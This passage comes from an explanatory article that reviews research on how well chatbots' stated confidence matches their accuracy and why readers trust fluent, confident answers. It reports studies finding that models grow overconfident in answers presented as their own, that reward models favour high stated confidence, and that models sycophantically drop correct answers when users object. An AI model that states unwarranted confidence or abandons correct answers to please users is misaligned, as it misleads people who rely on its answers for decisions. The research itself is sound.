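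Then they tested whether the models' confidence depended on who had given the answer, by putting the same answer either in the assistant's reply, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The table gives averages over the six models.

| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in its own answer | Calibration error, base model | Calibration error, answer shown as the model's | Calibration error, answer shown as the user's |
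|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 points | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The researchers planted each of the four options in turn, so three-quarters of the answers that appeared as the model's own were wrong, and many were answers it would never have chosen. The model's confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, because only one of them can be right. The total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. A chatbot that does this might give 75% confidence to the well fitting after naming it as the cause, and the same confidence to the house pipes after naming them instead.

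Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. This would be a sensible inference in ordinary use, since a model tends to write the answer it rates most likely, but here the researchers had inserted the answer. Part of the effect could also come from the wording, because the prompts differed both in where the answer appeared and in whether they called it "your answer" or "the answer".

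They propose showing the model its own answer as though the user had supplied it, then asking how confident it is in that answer. This requires no retraining and, as the table shows, cut the calibration error with every method. With the choice-of-phrases method, the error fell below that of the base models. A homeowner could try something similar by opening a new conversation and asking how likely it is that a fitting at the well causes blue-green stains, without mentioning that a chatbot said so.

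It is less clear how much the fix achieves, because the models did so badly without it. Exactly one in four of the planted answers was right, so a model that always replied "25%" would have had a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. When the answer was presented as the user's, the average Brier scores were 0.21 for the probability of "true", 0.35 for percentages and 0.18 for phrases. Only the phrases did better than the constant reply, and the difference was slight. Some individual results were good, such as Qwen3 (30B)'s score of 0.06 when choosing a phrase.

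The bias also appeared on maths problems, on questions about common misconceptions, and on a version of MMLU without answer options. It was 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for the three methods in GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI. Its strength varied, and on the multiple-choice questions Llama 3.1 (70B) raised its stated confidence by only about 2 points when the answer was its own.

### Reward models that favour high numbers

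In pretraining, a model scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, which is one reason to expect base models to be well calibrated. In post-training, the chatbot instead learns to write answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Developers train the reward model on people's ratings to predict which answers people would prefer, because people can't rate every answer the chatbot writes in training.

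Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and added a confidence rating out of 10 to each answer, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When the test compared two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high rating, even when the answer was bad. When the better answer had the low rating and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models preferred the worse answer much more often than they did without the ratings.

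A chatbot trained with such a reward model will score better by stating a confidence of 9 than a confidence of 3, whether or not its answer is right. The preference data used to train reward models generally contain no confidence numbers, so the bias probably has a more general source. It may arise because raters prefer answers that sound sure.

Leng and colleagues also tested two models before and after this kind of training, asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. The ratings were spread across the scale before the training but clustered at the top afterwards.

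It is harder to tell from their results whether the training made calibration worse. The paper says it did, but when Llama 3 (8B) answered directly, its calibration error rose on two of the six question sets and fell on the other four. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the error fell from 0.21 to 0.17 while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. A model's calibration error can fall this way just because it gets more answers right, even if its confidence doesn't change.

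Better evidence comes from two training runs that differed only in the reward model. In both, some prompts included a request for a numerical confidence, which the reward model could then score. One run used an ordinary reward model, and the other used one that researchers had adjusted to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. For Llama 3 (8B), the calibration error on CommonsenseQA was 0.22 with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with the adjusted one. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the errors were 0.55 and 0.40. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence, at least in small models that sometimes state their confidence during training.

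Training with the adjusted reward model taught the model to state lower confidence, but did much less to make it more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the AUC was 0.51 with the ordinary reward model and 0.56 with the adjusted one, which is about the same as for chatbot A in the example.

Biased reward models can't explain the whole effect of post-training, because they act on what the model says, and the rise of 15.8 points was in internal confidence. To explain that rise, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point to work by Xiao and colleagues, who argue that training on human preferences leads a model to concentrate its probability on one answer and neglect others that may be right. Benchmarks that reward guessing may also contribute. The comparison with base models covered post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much each cause matters.

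### A signal that the stated number doesn't follow

Two studies of models' inner workings suggest that at least some of a model's information about its own accuracy survives post-training, but that its stated confidence reflects little of it. This matters because a better way of asking for a model's confidence could not recover information that post-training had destroyed.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer every question 50 times and recorded how often each model got each question right. While a model processes text, its inner state is a long list of numbers, and the researchers found a weighted sum of those numbers that predicted this success rate. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. The researchers took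 the reading before the model began its answer and had not asked it about confidence.

A different weighted sum of the model's inner state predicted the confidence it would state. The weights in the two sums were almost unrelated. Their similarity never rose above 0.04, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Roughly speaking, the inner state could shift a long way towards "likely to be right" with hardly any effect on the confidence the model stated.

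The prompt also affected how closely the model's pattern for high confidence matched its pattern for high accuracy. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its chance of solving a problem, the two patterns were somewhat alike, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked the model to rate its chance and solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the patterns pointed away from each other. Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they took their readings at the end of the prompt, so the reversal appeared before the model had written any reasoning.

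To check that the accuracy signal was usable, researchers adjusted each model's inner state so that its stated confidence would follow the signal. On maths problems, the calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. Chatbot users can't make this adjustment because it requires access to the model's inner state. The signal is also of limited use for diagnosis. Because it is available before the model answers, it reflects how often the model gets similar questions right. It might indicate that a question about well water is hard, but not whether the fitting or the pipes is the wrong answer.

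Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce its stated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers then took wrong answers with high ratings, replaced each with the correct answer, and had the model rate again. They focused on cases where this change greatly reduced the model's tendency to give a high rating.

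In one example, the model had answered that Henry Feilden was an architect, when he was a politician. The researchers replaced "architect" with "politician", and the model's leaning towards high confidence ratings dropped. To check whether this happened because the new answer was true, they also tried "political leader", which is correct but worded differently, "priest", which is plausible but wrong, and "board game", which is nonsense. Across the questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the model's leaning towards high ratings by about the same amount. The paper concludes that the model's confidence depended on whether it had produced the answer, not on whether the answer was true.

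This applies to the cases that Zhao and colleagues selected. They set aside cases in which the correct answer raised the model's confidence, and found that different parts of the model were involved in those, so correctness does have some effect on these models' confidence. Within the selected cases, the same small group of parts, mostly in the middle and later layers, was involved across different sets of questions. This suggests a general tendency to state high confidence.

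Weakening those parts improved calibration, but the results again show why one score is not enough. On a set of factual questions called PopQA, Llama 3.2 (3B) began with a calibration error of 0.57. Overwriting the activity of ten parts cut the error to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A gentler adjustment left a larger calibration error of 0.063 but gave a better Brier score of 0.146. Presumably the gentler version kept more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, as chatbot C did, while the stronger one moved the model closer to chatbot B.

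Both studies fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models often answered a question instead of abstaining, even when they contained a signal that it was unanswerable. All this work used small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and commercial chatbots may not be built the same way internally.

### From percentages to words

Few people ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they usually get its confidence in words. Words are harder to score than numbers because they have no agreed values. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced their seven phrases evenly, so that "somewhat high" counted as 67% and "very high" as 100%. A model that used "very high" to mean 90% would have looked more overconfident than it was. The choice of scale affects the calibration errors for phrases more than the comparison between a model's own answers and a user's, since the researchers used the same scale for both.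 The bias towards the model's own answers was largest with phrases, which are the closest of the three methods to the way people talk, although the models were still replying to a direct question about their confidence.

Chatbots seem to rarely admit uncertainty without such a question. Tiller's test of health questions suggested this for models from early 2025, as he recorded only two refusals. But refusals are a crude measure of hedging, because a chatbot can express uncertainty without refusing to answer, for example by writing "this is most likely copper from a fitting".

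Counting a chatbot's hedges would not show whether its confidence matches its accuracy either. A chatbot that ends every reply with advice to consult a plumber hedges as uniformly as chatbot B, which said "65%" whatever the question. Its caution would help only if it appeared more often on wrong diagnoses than on right ones.

### Newer models

Models have become more accurate since most of these experiments, which changes how much confidence they can justifiably express. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* graded three chatbots on 150 answers each to patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. It rated 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers clinically acceptable, compared with 81.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.0% for Grok 4.1. Major factual errors appeared in 2.7%, 5.3% and 7.3% of answers respectively.

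When 88% of answers are acceptable, a fairly assured tone is justified on average. But if a chatbot used the same tone for all 150 answers, that tone wouldn't help a patient find the 18 that were not acceptable. As accuracy rises, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy can close by itself, but patients would still have trouble telling the good answers from the bad.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found a clear example of this in a narrow case study. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had each written a few sentences about happiness for a college exam. Lee asked six models to match each text to its writer and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. She ran the test many times in July 2026, changing the order of the texts. Random matching would get a third of the answers right.

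| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

(The correlations also include runs in which Lee told the models something about the texts or their writers.)

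GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within about a point of its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular match was almost no help in predicting whether that match was right. Claude Fable 5's average confidence was 27 points below its accuracy. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to give higher confidence when they were wrong, so anyone who double-checked only their less confident matches would have tended to miss their errors.

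Three short texts can't establish how well calibrated a model is in general, and Lee does not claim they can. She chose them because they go against expectations. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about season tickets for hockey. If formal writing usually comes from older people, even a well-calibrated guesser will look overconfident on a text chosen because it is an exception. Lee also had no human participants for comparison. The differences between the models are more informative than the size of any one model's gap between confidence and accuracy, since all six were given the same texts.

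The list of possible writers also made the task easier. With the list, Claude Fable 5 matched the teenager's text correctly in 33 of 36 attempts. When Lee removed it and asked for an estimate of the writer's age, the model was right in only 26% of attempts, even though she accepted any estimate within three years. A homeowner's question is more like the second test, because the chatbot has no short list that is sure to contain the cause.

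GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on this task than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released about two years earlier. Accuracy rose from 25% to 63%, and average confidence fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-4o never declined to answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer a person's age or gender from an anonymous piece of writing. But 12 of those 15 refusals came when Lee had said that the texts were from a community-college biology exam. When Lee didn't say where the texts came from, the model had the least to go on but still nearly always answered.

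## Why readers believe fluent and confident answers

The family with the stained sink knew little about copper, so they couldn't judge the chatbot's diagnosis on its content. They had to rely on other features of the reply, such as how confident it sounded, how easy it was to read, how long it was and whether it gave a reason. Psychologists call such features cues.

Confidence is a useful sign of accuracy if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. If a plumber sounds certain in 80% of the cases he diagnoses correctly and 40% of those he gets wrong, his certainty has a likelihood ratio of 2. A customer who started at even odds should then put the probability that he is right at about 67%. If a chatbot sounds certain in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, the ratio is 1, and its certainty should make no difference to the reader. Someone who has learned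 from plumbers and doctors to believe confident people may still believe a confident chatbot.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested whether people favour confident advisers. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in two of them an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought he was. Stone said that people also credit the more confident adviser with more correct judgements, "even when that is not the case" (Wake Forest University, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident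 financial advisors*, 2001). Price and Stone called this mental shortcut the confidence heuristic.

Judging accuracy by confidence often works well enough among people. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence and accuracy often go together, although the relationship can be weak and some studies find none. They also point out that advisers' incentives differ. Some earlier experiments rewarded advisers when the people they advised were right, which gave them a reason to be honest about their confidence. Many professional advisers earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. A chatbot trained to produce answers people prefer is arguably closer to the second kind of adviser.

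Sah and colleagues tested how people judge advisers whose confidence doesn't match their accuracy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and offered prizes for accuracy. Each participant got advice from one fictional adviser, whose stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each estimate. Confidence made the accurate advisers more credible, but participants gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

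In a second experiment, the researchers made information about the adviser's accuracy either unavailable or costly. Confident advisers then had more influence whether they were right or not. Participants were also less interested in buying the performance records of more confident advisers.

Diagnosing a household problem is usually more like the second experiment, because a laboratory test of the water costs money and takes time. If the finding carries over, a confident reply about the well fitting could make the family less likely to pay for the test that would show the reply was wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants were paying to see an adviser's past record, whereas the family would be paying to test a particular claim.

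People trust a language model's answer more when the model says it is sure, and less when it expresses doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions that a model had answered, and asked them to estimate from the text alone how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of their answers. The participants' estimates rose at each step for all three models tested (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). However, chatbots seem to express doubt rarely unless someone asks.

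Some people are suspicious of very high confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who tend to think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. When advisers made several predictions, people also treated variation in confidence as a sign of expertise, and an adviser who was less confident on average could seem more expert if their confidence varied more. By that standard, a chatbot that sounds equally sure about different problems, such as a broken refrigerator and a rash, should arouse suspicion, but a user who asks about only one problem can't see whether its confidence varies.

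### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily people take in information. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list many things that affect it. Some have nothing to do with whether a statement is true, such as the contrast between text and background, the font, the legibility of handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

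In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that students judged statements to be true more often when the text colour was easy to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The effect was small, roughly a quarter of the size of the usual effect of repetition, which makes statements seem truer when people have seen them before.

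Later evidence for the colour effect is mixed. In the two online studies reported in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but were no more likely to believe them. The researchers then combined their results with earlier ones and concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

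A chatbot shows its right and wrong answers in the same font and colour, so colour contrast can't explain why someone believes one of them. The fluency account applies to chatbots only if clear sentences and orderly structure affect belief as readable colours sometimes do, and the colour experiments didn't test that.

Treating fluency as a sign of truth may be reasonable if statements that are easy to process are usually true. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people learn this link from experience. In one of its three experiments, changing the link during a learning phase reversed the usual tendency to judge easy statements as true. In another, participants who had learned the opposite link from colour contrast then applied it to statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before.

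People may be able to learn to stop treating a chatbot's fluency as a sign of truth, but they would need to find out regularly which of its answers were wrong, and most users don't. They may instead be relying on what they have learned from human writers. A person who can explain clearly how water corrodes a copper pipe has usually spent some time learning about pipes, but a chatbot can explain the corrosion at a user's pipe fitting just as clearly whether or not the fitting is corroded.

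*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) offers some qualitative evidence that readers trust fluent answers. People evaluated answers from several anonymised chatbots over three rounds, with different tasks and rating forms each time. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on the form and fluency of the answers, and accepted some wrong answers that were well written. The study didn't compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer, so it can't show how much of this was due to fluency.

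### Length and the presence of a reason

A longer answer may seem to come from someone who knows more, and among people it sometimes does. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether readers also treat length as a sign of knowledge in a model's answers, and whether the extra text helps them.

They first measured how well 122 of their participants could judge ordinary explanations, which the models wrote without instructions about length or confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered short-answer trivia questions. The table gives the AUC for the model's internal confidence and for the readers' perceived confidence.

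| Model | AUC, internal confidence | AUC, readers' perceived confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones (a low AUC), even though the models' output probabilities were a much better guide. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also overconfident in the models. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' internal confidence was low, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Readers used to better performance would have overestimated both models. Overestimating them wouldn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

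The experiment on wording also varied the length of the replies. The shortest replies gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones had a median of 64 to 115. Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

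The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies with no explanation. The results were about four times as likely if length made no difference to this ability as if it did. This ratio is called a Bayes factor, and it works like the likelihood ratio in the plumbing example.

The change from nine words to a short explanation is the better test of whether giving any reason makes an answer more believable. One of the short explanations in the study gave a false reason for a correct answer. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but its reason was that velocity "is conserved in collisions". In fact, collisions conserve momentum, and the first cart slows down. A reader who knew no physics would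 have seen a definite answer followed by a scientific reason, and could not have told that the reason was wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a simple cue. They cite older research on persuasion, although one paper, by Oppenheimer, is about needlessly long words rather than long answers. Readers may also have tried to follow the explanations and failed. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. More careful reading might not have helped people who knew so little about the subject.

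### Errors inside an explanation

A chatbot can list the steps by which it supposedly reached its answer, which gives a reader more to check. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice when one of those steps is faulty. They had a model write step-by-step reasoning for 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, towards a verdict that the action was acceptable or unacceptable. They left some of the reasoning sound and put one kind of error into the rest. Each of the 800 participants read one example, said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

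| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants missed most of the omissions but caught about two-thirds of the other errors. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but they can notice a missing step only if they know it should be there. The chatbot's answer about the sink had this kind of gap. It gave a plausible account of the fitting but left out the house pipes. When Park and colleagues asked six AI models the same question, omissions were also the hardest errors for the models to catch, with detection rates between 30% and 68%.

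The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and the confident version used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with the hedged tone, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with the confident tone. Agreement and trust barely changed, and average trust was 2.56 for the hedged version and 2.70 for the other two.

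Park and colleagues say that a confident tone suppresses people's scrutiny, but their figures for tone need some care. They describe these figures as averages over the three kinds of error, but participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed examples, and none of the tone averages is that high. The averages fit much better if they also include the examples without errors. In that case, some of the drop in reported errors with a confident tone may come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. False alarms probably don't explain the whole drop, because they were fairly uncommon and the researchers report that tone had the strongest effect on omissions.

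Among participants who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Those who reported an error gave it 1.99. As one would expect, errors that readers miss seem to do almost no damage to trust. But the researchers didn't assign people to notice or miss the errors, and people who already trusted the system may have looked less hard for them. Even the average rating for sound reasoning was below the middle of the scale, so few of these participants trusted the system deeply.

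### Programmers who could test the answers

An early study of ChatGPT gave readers a much better chance to check its answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) at Purdue University took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, as later models are much better at programming.

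Researchers gave 12 programmers, most of them students, pairs of answers to the same question, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers had 20 minutes and could run code, search the web and read documentation, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. They still missed incorrect answers 39% of the time.

When the researchers asked why, seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions had made them believe it. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Two said they had trusted wrong answers because ChatGPT could imitate a human answer. These reasons match the cues in the experiments, but people aren't always aware of what persuaded them, and these participants were explaining mistakes the researchers had just pointed out.

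The researchers also compared the wording of ChatGPT's answers with that of human answers to 2,000 other questions. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", but no more words expressing certainty, such as "always". At least in this sample, ChatGPT's answers may have sounded confident more because they contained fewer hedges than because they contained strong claims. Kabir and colleagues also observed that people warned about a solution's side effects more often than ChatGPT did.

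Despite the style of ChatGPT's answers, the programmers rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21, and preferred them 65% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, but about 63% would have been wrong if they had picked at random, because the researchers had chosen eight questions of which ChatGPT had got five wrong. The comparison is based on 56 pairs of ratings.

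### Prior knowledge, high stakes and the limits of tone

The studies give surprisingly little evidence that people who know more about a topic depend less on cues, as we would expect if people use cues because they can't check the content. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right with those who expected to do worse. They found no clear difference in how well the two groups judged GPT-3.5's answers (an AUC of 0.60 against 0.58) or PaLM 2's. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between the programmers' familiarity with a topic and the errors they missed.

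Both studies relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, and those ratings can be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues also had few experts among their participants, who expected to answer only 30% to 45% of the questions on a typical topic correctly. Someone who knows the particular answer can recognize an error even in a fluent response. Illingworth spotted Claude's invented finding at once because the paper was his own, and he would presumably have done so however well Claude had written the summary.

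A reader's strong opinion can also outweigh the style of an answer. In the moral scenarios, answers with sound reasoning received an average trust rating of 4.45 when the verdict matched the standard answer and 1.97 when it went against it. In the second case, 27% of participants reported an error in the reasoning, although the researchers had classed it as sound. Across the whole study, trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Most people have views about right and wrong, but few have any about where copper comes from, so a homeowner has less basis for questioning a confident diagnosis.

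High stakes may make people read more carefully. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo found that adding arguments, even weak ones, made a message more persuasive to people with little personal stake in the issue. For people with more at stake, extra arguments helped only if they were good. A family about to pay for a new fitting has more reason to think about the answer than someone doing a paid online survey, and may be less impressed by its length. But the extra effort helps only if they can judge the argument, and everything the chatbot told them about copper and corrosion could be true even if its diagnosis is wrong. Participants in the weight-guessing study could win prizes for accuracy, but confident advisers still influenced them when they couldn't see how accurate the advice was.

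None of the studies with language models put participants' own money or health at risk. Most participants also read finished answers rather than having a conversation, and conversation may itself affect trust.

The results on tone seem to conflict, possibly because the studies measured different things. Steyvers and colleagues found that stated confidence strongly affected how likely people thought a particular answer was to be right. Park and colleagues found no effect on people's trust in the system to make similar judgements in future. A reader could think a confident answer slightly more likely to be right without changing their view of the system that wrote it.

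The studies also differed in design. Steyvers and colleagues put the model's confidence in the opening words and showed each participant 40 answers with different levels of it, so the contrast was hard to miss. Park and colleagues changed words within a longer piece of reasoning and showed each participant only one version. Most people who ask a chatbot about a stained sink also read only one reply and never see a less certain version. Tone may therefore affect them less than Steyvers and colleagues' comparison between "sure" and "not sure" suggests. A direct test would show each person one household diagnosis in one tone, then ask how likely it was to be right and whether they would pay for a test before buying the part.

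## What the chatbot does when it is told it is wrong

When the blue-green stains return, the family goes back to the same conversation and tells the chatbot that the new fitting hasn't helped. The chatbot might defend its diagnosis and say that the old stains just need scrubbing. It might agree with whatever cause the family suggests. It might apologise and blame the shower valve just as confidently as it blamed the fitting. Or it might say that it doesn't know where the copper is coming from and suggest a water test.

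How much the family can learn from the chatbot's reply depends on when it tends to reply that way. A defence is reassuring only if the chatbot defends right answers more often than wrong ones. ChatGPT kept recommending Pfister cartridges even after Greenspun had named the part that turned out to fit, so a chatbot can firmly defend a wrong answer. If it apologises and names a new cause, its earlier certainty was unreliable, and the family has no reason to trust its new certainty more. The returning stains are evidence against the fitting, which makes every other cause somewhat more likely, but they aren't evidence for the shower valve in particular. Admitting ignorance is useful if the chatbot does it mainly when its answer would have been wrong.

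### When agreement is worth nothing

Suppose the family says the house pipes must be to blame, and the chatbot agrees. If it would have agreed just as readily had they blamed the shower valve, its agreement gives them no evidence about which is at fault. This is the practical harm of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested how often Qwen2.5 (7B), a small open model, changes its answers when challenged. The model answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then tried different replies to those same answers. When the reply was only "I think that's wrong", with no reason or alternative answer, the model replaced 71 of its 119 right answers with wrong ones and corrected only 12 of its 81 errors. Challenging every answer this way cut accuracy from about 60% to 30%.

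Tran also had the user propose an answer. The model corrected 57 of its 81 errors (70%) when the user stated the right answer, and abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers (65%) when the user stated a plausible wrong one. So the model was only about 1.1 times as likely to change its answer when the user was right as when the user was wrong. A user who thought their own answer and the model's were equally likely to be right should have been only about 52% confident in their own after the model changed its answer.

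The wording of the challenge made a large difference. When the user also said that the model was wrong, it corrected 65 errors and abandoned only 30 right answers, a ratio of about 3.2. After the same kind of challenge, another model, Phi-4, corrected 50 of roughly 60 errors and abandoned 8 of roughly 140 right answers, so its agreement is far better evidence that its first answer was wrong. A homeowner can't easily tell which kind of model they are using. These ratios also leave out cases where the user and the model are both wrong, which may be common when nobody has tested the water.

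Post-training seems to be part of the cause. Tran cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and traced it partly to human ratings that reward agreement. Raters also prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings could teach a chatbot to state a diagnosis firmly and then drop it at the first objection.

Larger models can also give in to misleading arguments, at least when the user persists. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025) found that GPT-4o got only 27.32% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, under repeated arguments of this kind. That figure includes questions the model would have missed without pressure. The paper also found that sycophancy was increasing in newer open models.

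### Repeating a plain falsehood

Models are much better at resisting statements that are obviously false. Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona (Scientific Reports, 2026) gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated each one up to 50 times in a single conversation. Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of affirming the falsehoods, at 12.3% of its responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest, at about 0.08%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but accepted 18 by the fiftieth repetition. In 34 of the 100 conversations, it switched back and forth between rejecting and accepting the statement.

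All seven models are now old. The others were GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 (70B) and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers then replaced repetition with 33 increasingly heated prompts, from calm disagreement to insults. Most models gave way less often than before, according to Inc. Russia. GPT-3.5's rate fell to 2.6%, and GPT-4o's was 0.1%. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 1% to 22.2%, but its answers were often sarcastic, so the researchers couldn't always tell whether it had really agreed.

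We probably can't infer much about household faults from these low rates. The more obscure claims made up 18% of the statements but 23.4% of the cases in which a model agreed with a falsehood, and the researchers suggest that the models had seen less text about them. A model can use general knowledge to reject the claim that a square has five sides, but not to reject a homeowner's mistaken theory about the shower valve.

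A researcher's article in Stuff (2026) describes a test closer to an ordinary conversation. Models first wrote true and false statements about a film or book, then judged in a separate conversation whether the statements were true. When the researchers then confronted the models with the false statements, the models often accepted claims they had earlier identified as false.

### Why a correction stays in one conversation

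A chatbot composes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including the family's complaint and perhaps its own apology. This text can change the rest of the conversation considerably. AIhub (2026) describes research in which models' apparent beliefs drifted as text accumulated, without anyone trying to manipulate them. But the conversation doesn't change the model's parameters. If the family describes the stains in a new chat, or a neighbour describes the same stains, the correction isn't in the text and the chatbot can wrongly name the fitting as the cause again.

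Tran tested several ways of getting a model to correct its errors. Qwen2.5 (7B) corrected none of its 81 errors when the user asked it to answer again. Tran then tried asking repeatedly, starting a fresh chat, offering the model the option to abstain, and supplying the right answer. Tran repeated the tests on more questions and other models, following a plan fixed in advance. Each row of the table starts with the errors that remained after one repeat of the question and gives the share that each further step corrected.

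| Model | Surviving errors | Asked once more | Fresh chat | Offered abstention | Told the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B), first set | 81 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), second set | 230 | 3% | 5% | 0% | 92% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 160 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 89% |
| Mistral (7B) | 139 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 61 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% |

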